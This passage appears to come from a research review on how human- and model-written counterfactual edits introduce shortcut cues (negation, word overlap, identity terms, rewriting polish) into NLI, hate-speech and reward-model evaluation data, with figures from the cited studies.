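Joshi and He tested whether the skew affected classifiers by using counterexamples, which are pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. One set came from a stress test that appends "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which adds a negation word without changing the correct label. Accuracy on this set was 57.5% after training on unedited SNLI data and 49.6% after training on the same amount of human-edited data. On the other set, which consisted of ordinary MNLI examples, accuracy was 63.3% with unedited data and 55.7% with edited data.

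The two drops are similar in size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the standard deviations across runs were as high as 4.6 points. Negation may not account for the whole loss. RoBERTa trained on edited data also did almost four points worse on MNLI as a whole, so some of the drop could reflect a generally weaker classifier. Joshi and He don't report accuracy on contradictions that contain a negation word, which would help to settle this because a classifier that relies more on "not" should do better on them.

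Word overlap is the other shortcut, because a hypothesis in SNLI that reuses the premise's words is more likely to be entailed. Among examples where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the share of entailments was higher in the human-edited data than in the originals. One plausible reason is that the easiest way to make a hypothesis true is to copy the premise's wording, while a contradiction usually needs at least one new word.

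It is not known whether editing makes classifiers rely more on word overlap. Joshi and He tested classifiers on HANS, a challenge set of high-overlap pairs in which many hypotheses do not follow from their premises. For example, "The judge near the lawyer laughed" does not entail "The lawyer laughed", although it contains every word of it. On these non-entailed pairs, classifiers trained on unedited and edited data both scored below 10%, far worse than guessing. With scores so close to zero, the test could hardly show further harm from the edits. Human editing did not remove the reliance on overlap, but the only evidence that it made the problem worse comes from the label counts.

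### A new cue or a lost feature

In Joshi and He's linear model, edits can do two kinds of harm. A classifier loses an intended feature when the edits leave part of *x*ᵣ unchanged, and it gains a cue when they change *x*ₛ. Suppose *x*ₛ measures how much negation a text contains, and editors add an amount *z*ₛ when making a text negative and remove the same amount when making one positive. If every text is edited, the average of *x*ₛ in the augmented set is *z*ₛ/2 for negative texts and −*z*ₛ/2 for positive ones. The original mean, μₛ, cancels out, so the new correlation depends only on the editors' habit and can be weaker or stronger than the old one.

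The two harms need different tests for negation. Pairs in which adding "not" changes the true label test whether the classifier still responds to negation, and the 55.0% after insertion training came from such pairs. Counterexamples, which contain "not" but are not contradictions, test whether the classifier treats the word as proof of a contradiction, and the scores of 49.6% and 55.7% came from these. A classifier that ignored "not" would do badly on the pairs but, as far as negation is concerned, well on the counterexamples. Deleting all negation edits from an augmented set could therefore remove the cue but leave the classifier with too few examples in which negation matters.

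Low accuracy on an unaligned test does not always show which harm has occurred. A classifier trained on insertions may have stopped using negation. Or it may have learned to associate extra words with the neutral label, because in SNLI adding a detail such as "tall" often makes an entailed hypothesis neutral. This new cue would also cause errors on sentences with an added "not". Joshi and He attribute their results to a lost feature, which fits their model, but they did not test for the alternative.

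### Negation in edits written by language models

No known study has repeated the negation test on edits written by a language model, whether an early generator such as Polyjuice or a prompted model from 2025 or 2026. The closest results come from broader tests. Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers label GPT-2's edits and added 1,574 of them to 20,000 SNLI training examples. RoBERTa scored 65.1% on the whole NLI stress test, which includes negation, whether it was trained with these edits or with the same number of extra unedited examples. *DISCO* (2022) reports that GPT-3's edits of SNLI improved accuracy on most of a group of robustness tests, including a stress test. Total accuracy can stay the same or improve even if accuracy on negation falls.

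Polyjuice has a control code for negation, a label added to the prompt to request this type of edit. Of 300 prompts, only 5% produced a negation edit without the code, compared with 47% with it. Polyjuice learned this type of edit partly from people, since about a third of the negation pairs in its training data were crowdworkers' edits of IMDb reviews.

Wu and colleagues also used the code to probe a RoBERTa classifier that had not trained on any of Polyjuice's edits. They had Polyjuice negate the hypotheses of 895 NLI examples that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Inserting "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of those changes were right, but others were clear errors. For example, the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window" doesn't contradict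 "No woman is looking out the window", since there may be other women. The results show a shortcut learned from human-written data and give a reason to count "no" and "not" separately when testing edited data.

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, come closest to measuring how often a larger model edits by negation. They had GPT-3 rewrite MNLI hypotheses to turn entailments into contradictions and the reverse, then classified the edits with Polyjuice's rules. With a prompt containing only instructions and examples, 1,400 of 9,482 edits (15%) were negations, such as changing "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". With the paper's proposed method, which adds words from retrieved texts to the prompt, 691 of 9,273 (7%) were negations. On short film reviews, 161 of Polyjuice's 2,008 edits were negations, compared with 81 of 2,016 by GPT-3 with retrieved words.

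Among the edits that the rules could classify, negation makes up 24% of GPT-3's plain edits and 3% of the human SNLI edits. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the crowdworkers also had to write neutral examples, for which "not" is less useful. More importantly, the counts do not separate the two directions. If negation were equally common in both, "not" would not be tied to either label. The example about taxes suggests an imbalance, but one example is not enough to establish it.

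Other studies describe the same tendency without measuring it by direction. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods for editing factual claims and observed that most of them, including language models, tended to add "not" or swap in an antonym. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) lists negation as one of four ways in which ChatGPT made summaries false, and notes that the mix of edit types depends heavily on the editing model. Figures for GPT-3 or ChatGPT are therefore a poor guide to current generators.

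A negation edit may also change more than the negation. According to *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024), Polyjuice's negated sentences often add unrelated content, such as a dining room or Germany. Zhu and colleagues used Polyjuice's negation edits as extra training data for a classifier that checks claims against several pieces of evidence. Accuracy fell on all nine test sets, from 53.0% to 46.3% in the worst case. A trained classifier estimated that only 61% of the edits had the intended label, and some edits made no sense. Wrong labels and garbled text could therefore explain the drop in accuracy as easily as a negation cue.

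Newer models write more fluently but still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on paired prompts that differed only in a negation. When a model had answered the original prompt correctly, it changed its answer under negation only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. A model with this weakness could mislabel negated copies, whether it serves as the generator or the judge. The paper uses "negation bias" to mean a model's preference for one particular answer under negation, which is unrelated to the association between "not" and contradiction in NLI.

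Model-written edits provide direct evidence on word overlap. Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa, another pretrained network, on all of MNLI. It scored 68.2% on HANS, which left room for change in either direction. Adding GPT-3's plain edits, about 3% of the training data, lowered the score to 64.4%. Adding the edits made with retrieved words instead raised it to 72.6%. Scores varied by less than half a point between runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the loss to GPT-3's preference for simple changes. Wrong labels are another possible cause, although about 40% of the MNLI edits made with retrieved words were also mislabelled, and adding that set raised the score.

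The researchers didn't measure how GPT-3's edits changed the link between word overlap and entailment. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis produces a contradiction with high overlap, which ought to weaken that link. But a classifier could learn from such pairs that high overlap means entailment unless a negation word is present. That rule would fail on sentences like the one about the judge and the lawyer, where the hypothesis isn't entailed even though it doesn't contain "not".

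## Identity words added or deleted to flip a label

Labels for sexism and hate speech depend on whom a text attacks, so an editor can often flip them by adding or deleting the name of a group. Deleting the name can make a hostile post harmless, and adding one can make a rude post hateful. If many editors do this, words such as "women" and "immigrants" end up mostly in texts with the harmful label. A classifier that learns this pattern may flag posts by people who only mention their own identity or report abuse.

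### Why editors change the group

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, define hate as abusive speech that targets a group characteristic, such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Abuse that targets no such group isn't hate speech under this definition, so removing the group flips the label even if the hostility stays. One human editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". An invented example of the reverse edit changes "The new drivers here are careless" to "The women drivers here are careless".

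Editors can also keep the mention of a group and change what the text says about it. For *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers 20 cents per edit to make sexist statements non-sexist. One example in the instructions was changing "women are usually not as smart as men" to "women are usually not as tall as men".

Sen and colleagues (2021) used word lists to count the kinds of change in these edits and in those by Vidgen's trained annotators. About 79% of the sexism edits added or removed a gender word. The hate speech edits were more varied, with 55% changing an emotion word, 23% an identity term and 21% a gender word. An edit could count in more than one category.

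Whether the edits strengthen an identity word as a cue for sexism depends on how often they delete it. Suppose a training set has 500 sexist texts, 450 of which name a gender, and 500 non-sexist texts, 200 of which do. Of the texts that name a gender, 69% are sexist. Developers then replace a random half of the non-sexist texts with sexist texts edited to be non-sexist. The share rises to 75% if only 50 of the 250 edited texts still name a gender, but falls to 58% if 225 do.

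The real sexism dataset has this one-sided form. Samory and colleagues limited the copies to half of the non-sexist class to keep classifiers from learning the workers' wording. This limit makes such cues less useful but does not remove them.

Their logistic regression classifies a text by adding up a weight for each word. When the training data included edited copies, the weight of "girl" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80. "Women", which had not been among the five strongest signs, now had a weight of 3.19. "People" became a stronger sign of a non-sexist text, moving from −1.11 to −1.77, and "person" joined it in the top five. Both words are natural replacements for a deleted gender word.

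The word "Kat" dropped out of the top five signs of a non-sexist text. Kat was a television host whom many tweets in the collection insulted. Samory and colleagues consider the new weights an improvement because they are less specific to the collection. The edits weakened one shortcut, but the classifier also began to rely more on mentions of gender.

### False positives after training on human edits

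Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for the harm this could cause. They trained logistic regression and BERT classifiers on the same two sets of human edits and compared the results with those of classifiers trained on equal amounts of unedited data. Edited copies made up about half of the hate speech training set and a quarter of the sexism set.

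One test used harmful and harmless posts from other datasets, all containing a gender word or an identity term. The other used HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases that includes harmless statements such as "I love" followed by a group's name. For sexism, the researchers used only the HateCheck cases about women. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts a classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts it doesn't flag. Each cell gives the result without edited copies, then with them.

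| Task and test | Classifier | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, identity posts | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, identity posts | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| Hate speech, identity posts | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, identity posts | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
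| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |

F1 rose in every row, but false positives also rose in all but one. In the first row, BERT caught about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist posts but wrongly flagged about 220 more of the 1,046 harmless ones. An overall score does not show this tradeoff, which matters to people whose harmless posts a platform removes.

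The increase doesn't prove that BERT relied more on gender words, because a classifier that flags more posts of every kind also has more false positives and fewer misses. BERT did get better at separating sexist posts from harmless ones, as the gap between the percentages it flagged in each group grew from 20 to 30 points. A comparison with harmless posts that mention no identity would help settle the question, but the study doesn't report a separate rate for them.

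Sen and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by separating the edits. Edited copies made up 20% of each classifier's training data. Some classifiers got only copies with a changed gender or identity word, some got only copies with other edits, and some got an equal mix. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rates for both tasks when the copies contained only identity edits. For hate speech, the mix lowered false positives without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the identity posts from other datasets.

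The clearest figures come from logistic regression on held-out posts from the original sexism data. Its false positive rate was 0.35 after training on gender-word edits, 0.23 with other edits and 0.25 with the mix. The miss rates were almost identical, at 0.28, 0.28 and 0.27, so a general tendency to flag posts can't explain the difference. BERT's false positive rates on the same posts differed less, at 0.29, 0.27 and 0.25.

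The exception in the table is BERT on HateCheck for hate speech, where false positives fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Among the cases that only the classifier trained without copies got wrong, the researchers found positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that the many emotion-word edits in the hate speech data taught BERT to handle these. Vidgen's annotators did write copies like "It's wonderful having gay people round here", which keep the group and reverse the sentiment.

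HateCheck may also have been an unusually easy test for models trained on these data. Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known classifier weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck targets similar ones. They found 21 entries that matched HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation, and warn that the two datasets are not fully independent. The overlap cannot fully explain the result, because logistic regression trained on the same copies had more false positives on HateCheck rather than fewer.

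### Human and machine edits compared

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compares the two collections of human edits with edited copies from three generators: Polyjuice, the GPT-2 editor used in the negation studies; the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, an open model from Google; and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Flan-T5 and ChatGPT received prompts similar to the crowdworkers' instructions. The researchers assumed that every generated copy had the opposite label to its original, since a main purpose of automation is to avoid manual checks.

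They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source, with five runs per source, and tested it on HateCheck and several datasets from elsewhere. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result outside the training data, and ChatGPT's edits did better than those of the other two generators. For sexism, ChatGPT's edits performed closer to the human ones, and a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Two other types of classifier showed much the same pattern.

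The edits differed greatly in size. The table gives the average number of words or word pieces changed and the similarity in meaning between copy and original, where 1 means identical.

| Editor | Changes, sexism | Changes, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
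| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the sexism data, ChatGPT changed almost five times as many words as the crowdworkers. It turned "Women have more intuition than men" into "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender", which drops both "women" and "men" and adds a stock phrase. Like the crowdworkers, it often deleted gender words to remove sexism. In the hate speech data, it removed gender and identity words more often than the human editors did.

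To find out which copies a classifier learns easily, Sen and colleagues scored each one by how much its text helps RoBERTa to predict its assigned label:

score = log₂ *p*(label given the text) − log₂ *p*(label given no text).

With two equally common labels, a text scores 1 if it makes the classifier certain of the correct label and below 0 if it points to the wrong one. The researchers ran a regression to see which properties of a copy were associated with a high score.

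Among 4,606 hate speech copies, those by ChatGPT were easier to learn than human ones (a coefficient of 0.060), while those by Flan-T5 (−0.102) and Polyjuice (−0.127) were harder. Copies that added an identity word to make a text hateful were also easier to learn (0.099), although the general coefficient for added identity words (−0.046) offsets nearly half of that effect. The researchers warn that such copies could strengthen the link between identity terms and the hateful label and cause more false positives. In the sexism data, where every copy is labeled non-sexist, deleting a gender word made copies easier to learn and adding one made them harder. ChatGPT's sexism copies were not significantly easier to learn than human ones.

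A telltale cue in ChatGPT's copies could explain the high scores, but so could blunt insults, which are easier to classify than subtle ones and which a classifier should recognise. Sen and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second, in which human edits are more ambiguous and ambiguous examples help a classifier to generalise.

ChatGPT wrote all five of the easiest hate speech copies, and all contain the word "filthy". Four insult a group that the original already mentioned (a nationality, a religion or people from Africa), so the insult, rather than an added identity word, flipped the label. The fifth calls the coronavirus a "filthy disease". That isn't hate speech under the usual definition, because a disease is not a protected group, yet RoBERTa predicted the assigned label "hate" with almost maximum confidence. This looks like a direction cue, but five examples picked for their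 extreme scores can't show how common the pattern is.

### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

ChatGPT's weaker results could come from failed label flips rather than artifacts. Two of the researchers labelled 100 copies from each generator for each task and found that ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate speech cases. Across all three generators, the failure rates were 57% and 70%, which implies that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together failed about 79% and 84% of the time. Samory and colleagues' checkers judged only 2.3% of the crowdworkers' edits still sexist, and the researchers discarded those.

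These errors would affect the hate speech task much more than the sexism task. Copies made up half of the hate speech training data, so a 42% failure rate means that about 21% of all the labels were wrong. In the sexism data, where copies made up a quarter, about 3.5% were wrong. ChatGPT also came closer to the human edits on sexism than on hate speech, as one would expect if wrong labels caused much of the gap. This comparison is only suggestive, because ChatGPT also had to write hateful text for only one of the tasks.

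Some of the failures were refusals, in which ChatGPT apologized instead of writing a hateful version. The researchers' filter caught only those containing the phrase "As a language model", so the other refusals went into the training data with the label "hate". Four of the five hate speech copies with the lowest scores were such refusals.

A refusal could also be a cue to the direction of the flip, because ChatGPT refuses mainly when the target label is hateful. RoBERTa evidently had not learned this cue. The lowest score, −4.4, means the classifier gave "hate" a probability of about 2%. So a cue can be almost perfectly tied to a label and still have little effect, perhaps because it is too rare. Removing the failed copies and retraining could separate the effect of wrong labels from that of artifacts, but the study didn't do this.

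### A shortcut or part of the intended feature

Researchers disagree on whether a classifier should use identity words. In 2021, Sen and colleagues treated gender words as "core" features of sexism and identity terms as core features of hate speech. They found that classifiers trained on edited copies ranked these words higher, and counted this as evidence that the method works. This view is reasonable because hate speech by definition targets a group, and a classifier that ignored the target couldn't tell hate speech from ordinary rudeness.

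The opposing view is that an identity word alone is weak evidence that a text is hateful, because people also name groups when they describe themselves, praise others or object to abuse. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, found that detectors gave texts higher hatefulness scores merely for mentioning certain groups. Sen and colleagues (2022) likewise treat greater reliance on identity words as a possible source of bias.

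The distinction between necessity and sufficiency, which helped with the word "not", reconciles much of this. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) note that "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" isn't, so the identity word should be necessary for a hateful prediction but not sufficient. To measure both properties in six BERT classifiers, none trained on edited copies, they had a version of GPT-2 replace either the identity word or the words around it.

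In a classifier trained on tweets labeled for hate speech, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" had 0.29. The classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women. Too little reliance on identity also caused errors. Identity words were less necessary for a classifier trained on the same tweets labeled for abuse in general, and it flagged 37% of harsh statements about objects such as cauliflower. The hate speech classifier flagged 5% of them.

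Counterfactual edits can teach a classifier that a text must target a group to be hate speech, or that naming a group is not enough to make it hate speech. Changing "females" to "AI" teaches the first, because the edited text is hostile but harmless without a group, but it gives no example of a harmless text that names a group. Changing "smart" to "tall" does, which helps teach the second. An augmented set needs both kinds of edit, which fits the finding that a mix of edits produced fewer false positives for hate speech. An identity word is best regarded as part of the intended feature when something hateful accompanies it, and as a shortcut when the classifier reacts to it alone.

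### Newer models

No published study appears to compare human edits with edits by models from 2025 or 2026 for either task. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses eight language models to produce training data about 34 identity groups, but the models write hate speech from scratch instead of editing existing posts. Current models probably flip labels more reliably than GPT-3.5, and they may refuse requests for hateful text more or less often. It is unclear whether they still tend to delete mentions of the group.

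Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had four current models classify HateCheck sentences that differ only in the group named. False positive differences between groups largely disappeared. The remaining gaps in the full test suite came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed, which the suite includes only for those groups. But two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They often described these statements as personal dislike of an individual. Giving them a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

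These models classified text from a prompt, without training on edited copies, so the results don't test whether the copies create a bias. They do matter for checking labels, because a model with this weakness, if used as a judge, could approve a copy as harmless when it still attacked women. A classifier trained on many such copies would learn to miss hate against women, even if the judge handled every other group correctly.

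## Length, phrasing and corrected errors in model-rewritten text

To flip a label, a generator has to change something relevant to it, such as an insult or the name of a group, but it usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) scrambled the spelling of a film review so that it began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", then asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o returned "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and corrected every other misspelling as well. A classifier can use changes like this to tell that a model wrote the text. Such changes can also affect how well a feature predicts the label, depending on what the generator does when flipping the label in each direction.

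### What models change unasked

The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary revision, where the goal was not to flip a label. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars, then compared the results with the students' own revisions. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models' versions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

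The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have prompted some of these changes. But the comments can't explain all of them, because the models added even more emotional words without the comments. In those general revisions, words with positive associations rose by 37% to 54% and words with negative associations by 24% to 38%.

Rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model that changed vocabulary and meaning the most was gpt-5-mini, which is also the generator in Román Jaimes's NLI system, though it has less room to change the meaning in a photo caption than in an essay.

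Models differ in how they change the text they rewrite. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), three open models edited 1,000 human-written documents, using 31 prompts that ranged from grammar correction to adding detail. The strongest effect was a fall in the share of content words, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". The average fall was 3.1 times the standard deviation of the changes, so the share must have fallen in nearly every document. It probably rose in the essays revised for Abdulhai and colleagues, which gained nouns and adjectives and lost pronouns and determiners. Among the three open models, only GPT-OSS 120B kept the word count roughly constant.

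Edits that flip a text's label are similarly polished. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) used short film reviews to compare language models with programs that substitute single words. Text from the substitution programs became less fluent, by a standard measure, as they replaced more words, but the language models' most heavily changed copies tended to be their most fluent.

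Professional editing can also produce some of this polish. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran AI detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the AI-authorship scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. A classifier that can recognise a generator's copies may therefore have learned to detect tidy writing in general.

An unrequested change can also affect the intended feature, such as signs of the author's age in a dataset labelled by age. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers more often placed authors in older age groups after language models had rewritten their texts.

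### When an unrequested change predicts the label

Take any feature that one can count, such as typing errors per 1,000 words. Let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be its averages in positive and negative originals, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ its averages in the copies aimed at positive and negative. If the labels are equally common and every original has one copy, the difference between positive and negative texts in the augmented set is

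½[(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)].

A feature that the generator doesn't change stays in the text when the label changes, so *b*₁ equals *a*₀, *b*₀ equals *a*₁, and the difference is zero. This balancing neutralised "horror". But a generator that overwrites the feature disrupts this balance. Suppose positive originals have 2 errors per 1,000 words and negative ones have 6, perhaps because angry people type carelessly.

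| What the generator does | Copies aimed at positive | Copies aimed at negative | All positive texts | All negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors alone | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrects all errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrects errors only when writing positive copies | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the generator treats both directions alike, so clean spelling is only a source cue. Half of the old correlation between errors and negative reviews still remains because the copies lack the errors that would have offset it. In the third row, the correction is also a direction cue, and three-quarters of the old difference remains.

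Length works a little differently because a generator usually adds to the original length instead of replacing it. If it adds 20 words to every copy, length helps distinguish copies from originals but stays balanced across labels. If it adds 30 words to negative copies and 10 to positive ones, negative texts in the augmented set end up 10 words longer on average than positive ones. Such an imbalance is likely in NLI, because a writer can often make a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail and entailed by removing one.

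A stock phrase is a source cue if the generator uses it for every target label, but some phrases suit one label better. Reber and colleagues print ten examples in which GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of chatbot responses. Two of the six responses it made positive now began with "Certainly!", and none of the four it made negative did. Ten examples are too few to establish a habit, but phrases like "Certainly!" are worth counting separately for each direction.

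### Rewriting twice to measure a reward model

Reber and colleagues wanted to explain reward models, not augment training data. A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number, *R*(*x*, *y*), that rates how good the response is. Developers train chatbots to produce responses that score highly, so they need to know what the score depends on, for instance whether it rises with length or cheerfulness.

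Let *W* be 1 if a response has the attribute in question and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest method subtracts the average reward of responses without the attribute from the average reward of those with it. But if the negative responses in the data also contain more typing errors, this "naive" method mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of the errors. The quantity that Reber and colleagues want is the average treatment effect,

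E[*R*(*X*, *Y*(1)) − *R*(*X*, *Y*(0))],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. The data contain just one version of each response, so a language model has to write the other. Write Re(*y*, *w*) for the text it produces when told to give *y* the attribute value *w*.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite and averages the differences:

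- if *W* = 1: *R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0))
- if *W* = 0: *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*x*, *y*)

The double-rewrite estimator, which gives RATE its name (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), has the language model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original attribute value. It then compares the two rewritten texts and ignores the reward of the original:

- if *W* = 1: *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0))
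- if *W* = 0: *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether an IMDb review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore, and added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch its first letter between vowel and consonant, and rewrote the result to switch it back. The table uses two of their examples. The first review, about favourite stars, had typing errors in 30% of its words, and the second had none added.

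| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, errors added | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The reward model gives lower scores to reviews with typing errors, and GPT-4o removed those errors while changing the first word. As a result, the single-rewrite differences average −1.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes reviews that start with a vowel. The double-rewrite differences average −0.05, because both texts in each comparison have clean spelling. In the full experiment, too, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

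### Why the errors cancel, and when they do not

The proof divides a response into three parts. *W* is the attribute, *Z* is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything that rewriting might change by accident, such as spelling. It rests on two assumptions:

1. Each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o need not correct every error, but it must be equally likely to correct one whichever way it is changing the attribute.
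2. The reward is a sum of two terms, *R*(*X*, *Y*) = *R*₁(*X*, *W*, *Z*) + *R*₂(*X*, ξ), so that spelling adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the sentiment or topic.

For a response with *W* = 1, the expected double-rewrite difference is then

[*R*₁(*x*, 1, *z*) + E *R*₂(*x*, ξ″)] − [*R*₁(*x*, 0, *z*) + E *R*₂(*x*, ξ′)],

where ξ′ comes from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. Both come from the same distribution, so the two *R*₂ terms are equal and cancel. What remains is the effect of the attribute. The same argument works for *W* = 0. Reber and colleagues conclude that the estimate is correct on average and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* with *n* responses. They stress that the assumptions are merely sufficient, and that the theorem's purpose is to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

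The first assumption fails if an unrequested change depends on the direction of the edit. To see how much damage this does, let *a*₁, *a*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₀ now stand for the average of the *R*₂ term in originals and rewrites with each attribute value. The double-rewrite estimate is off by *b*₁ − *b*₀. If the two attribute values are equally common, the single-rewrite estimate is off by

½[(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)],

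the same expression as for the augmented set. The second rewrite thus removes the part of the error that was already in the data, but keeps all of the part that the generator introduced for one direction. If the originals had no such correlation, rewriting twice actually doubles the error.

Suppose GPT-4o began every positive rewrite with "Certainly!", that this phrase raised the reward by 0.4, and that no original contained it. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of sentiment would be 0.2 too high, and the double-rewrite estimate 0.4 too high. The double-rewrite figure assumes that GPT-4o deletes the phrase when it makes the text negative again. If it keeps the phrase, both texts in half of the comparisons contain it, and the double-rewrite error is also 0.2. One of the printed examples ends up as "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a disappointing example", which suggests that GPT-4o does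 sometimes keep it.

Keeping a change from one rewrite in the next can help in the same way when the meaning drifts. In the second review of the typing-error table, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the invented break-up, so it has little influence on the comparison.

Failure of the second assumption is subtler. If a reward model penalizes bad spelling more in praise than in criticism, the double-rewrite estimate measures the effect of sentiment in well-spelled text, which may be useful but differs from the effect in the original, badly spelled text.

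In a second experiment, closer to text classification, Reber and colleagues treated a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as a reward model and tested whether longer reviews made it predict a positive label. They selected IMDb reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

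For several reward models in actual use, the naive method gave a much larger effect of length than the double-rewrite method did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" often attributed to reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The second rewrite is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Later work hasn't always adopted it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe what a reward model prefers. To check a description, the system adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first reward rises and the second falls. Both checks compare an original with a single rewrite, so polish that raises the reward would help a description pass the first check and make the second harder to pass.

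Their results are compatible with such an effect. They trained nine versions of the explainer with feedback from these checks, and in eight of them more descriptions passed the first check than the second (65.3% against 58.6% in one case). However, this may be because adding a behaviour is easier than removing it. Requiring descriptions to pass both checks gives some protection against false explanations, though it probably also rejects some true ones.

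### How recognisable generators are

A source cue can mislead a classifier only if the classifier can detect it. A particular model's writing is easy to detect, at least in long passages. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, so much of the signal comes from word choice. Typical phrases included "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

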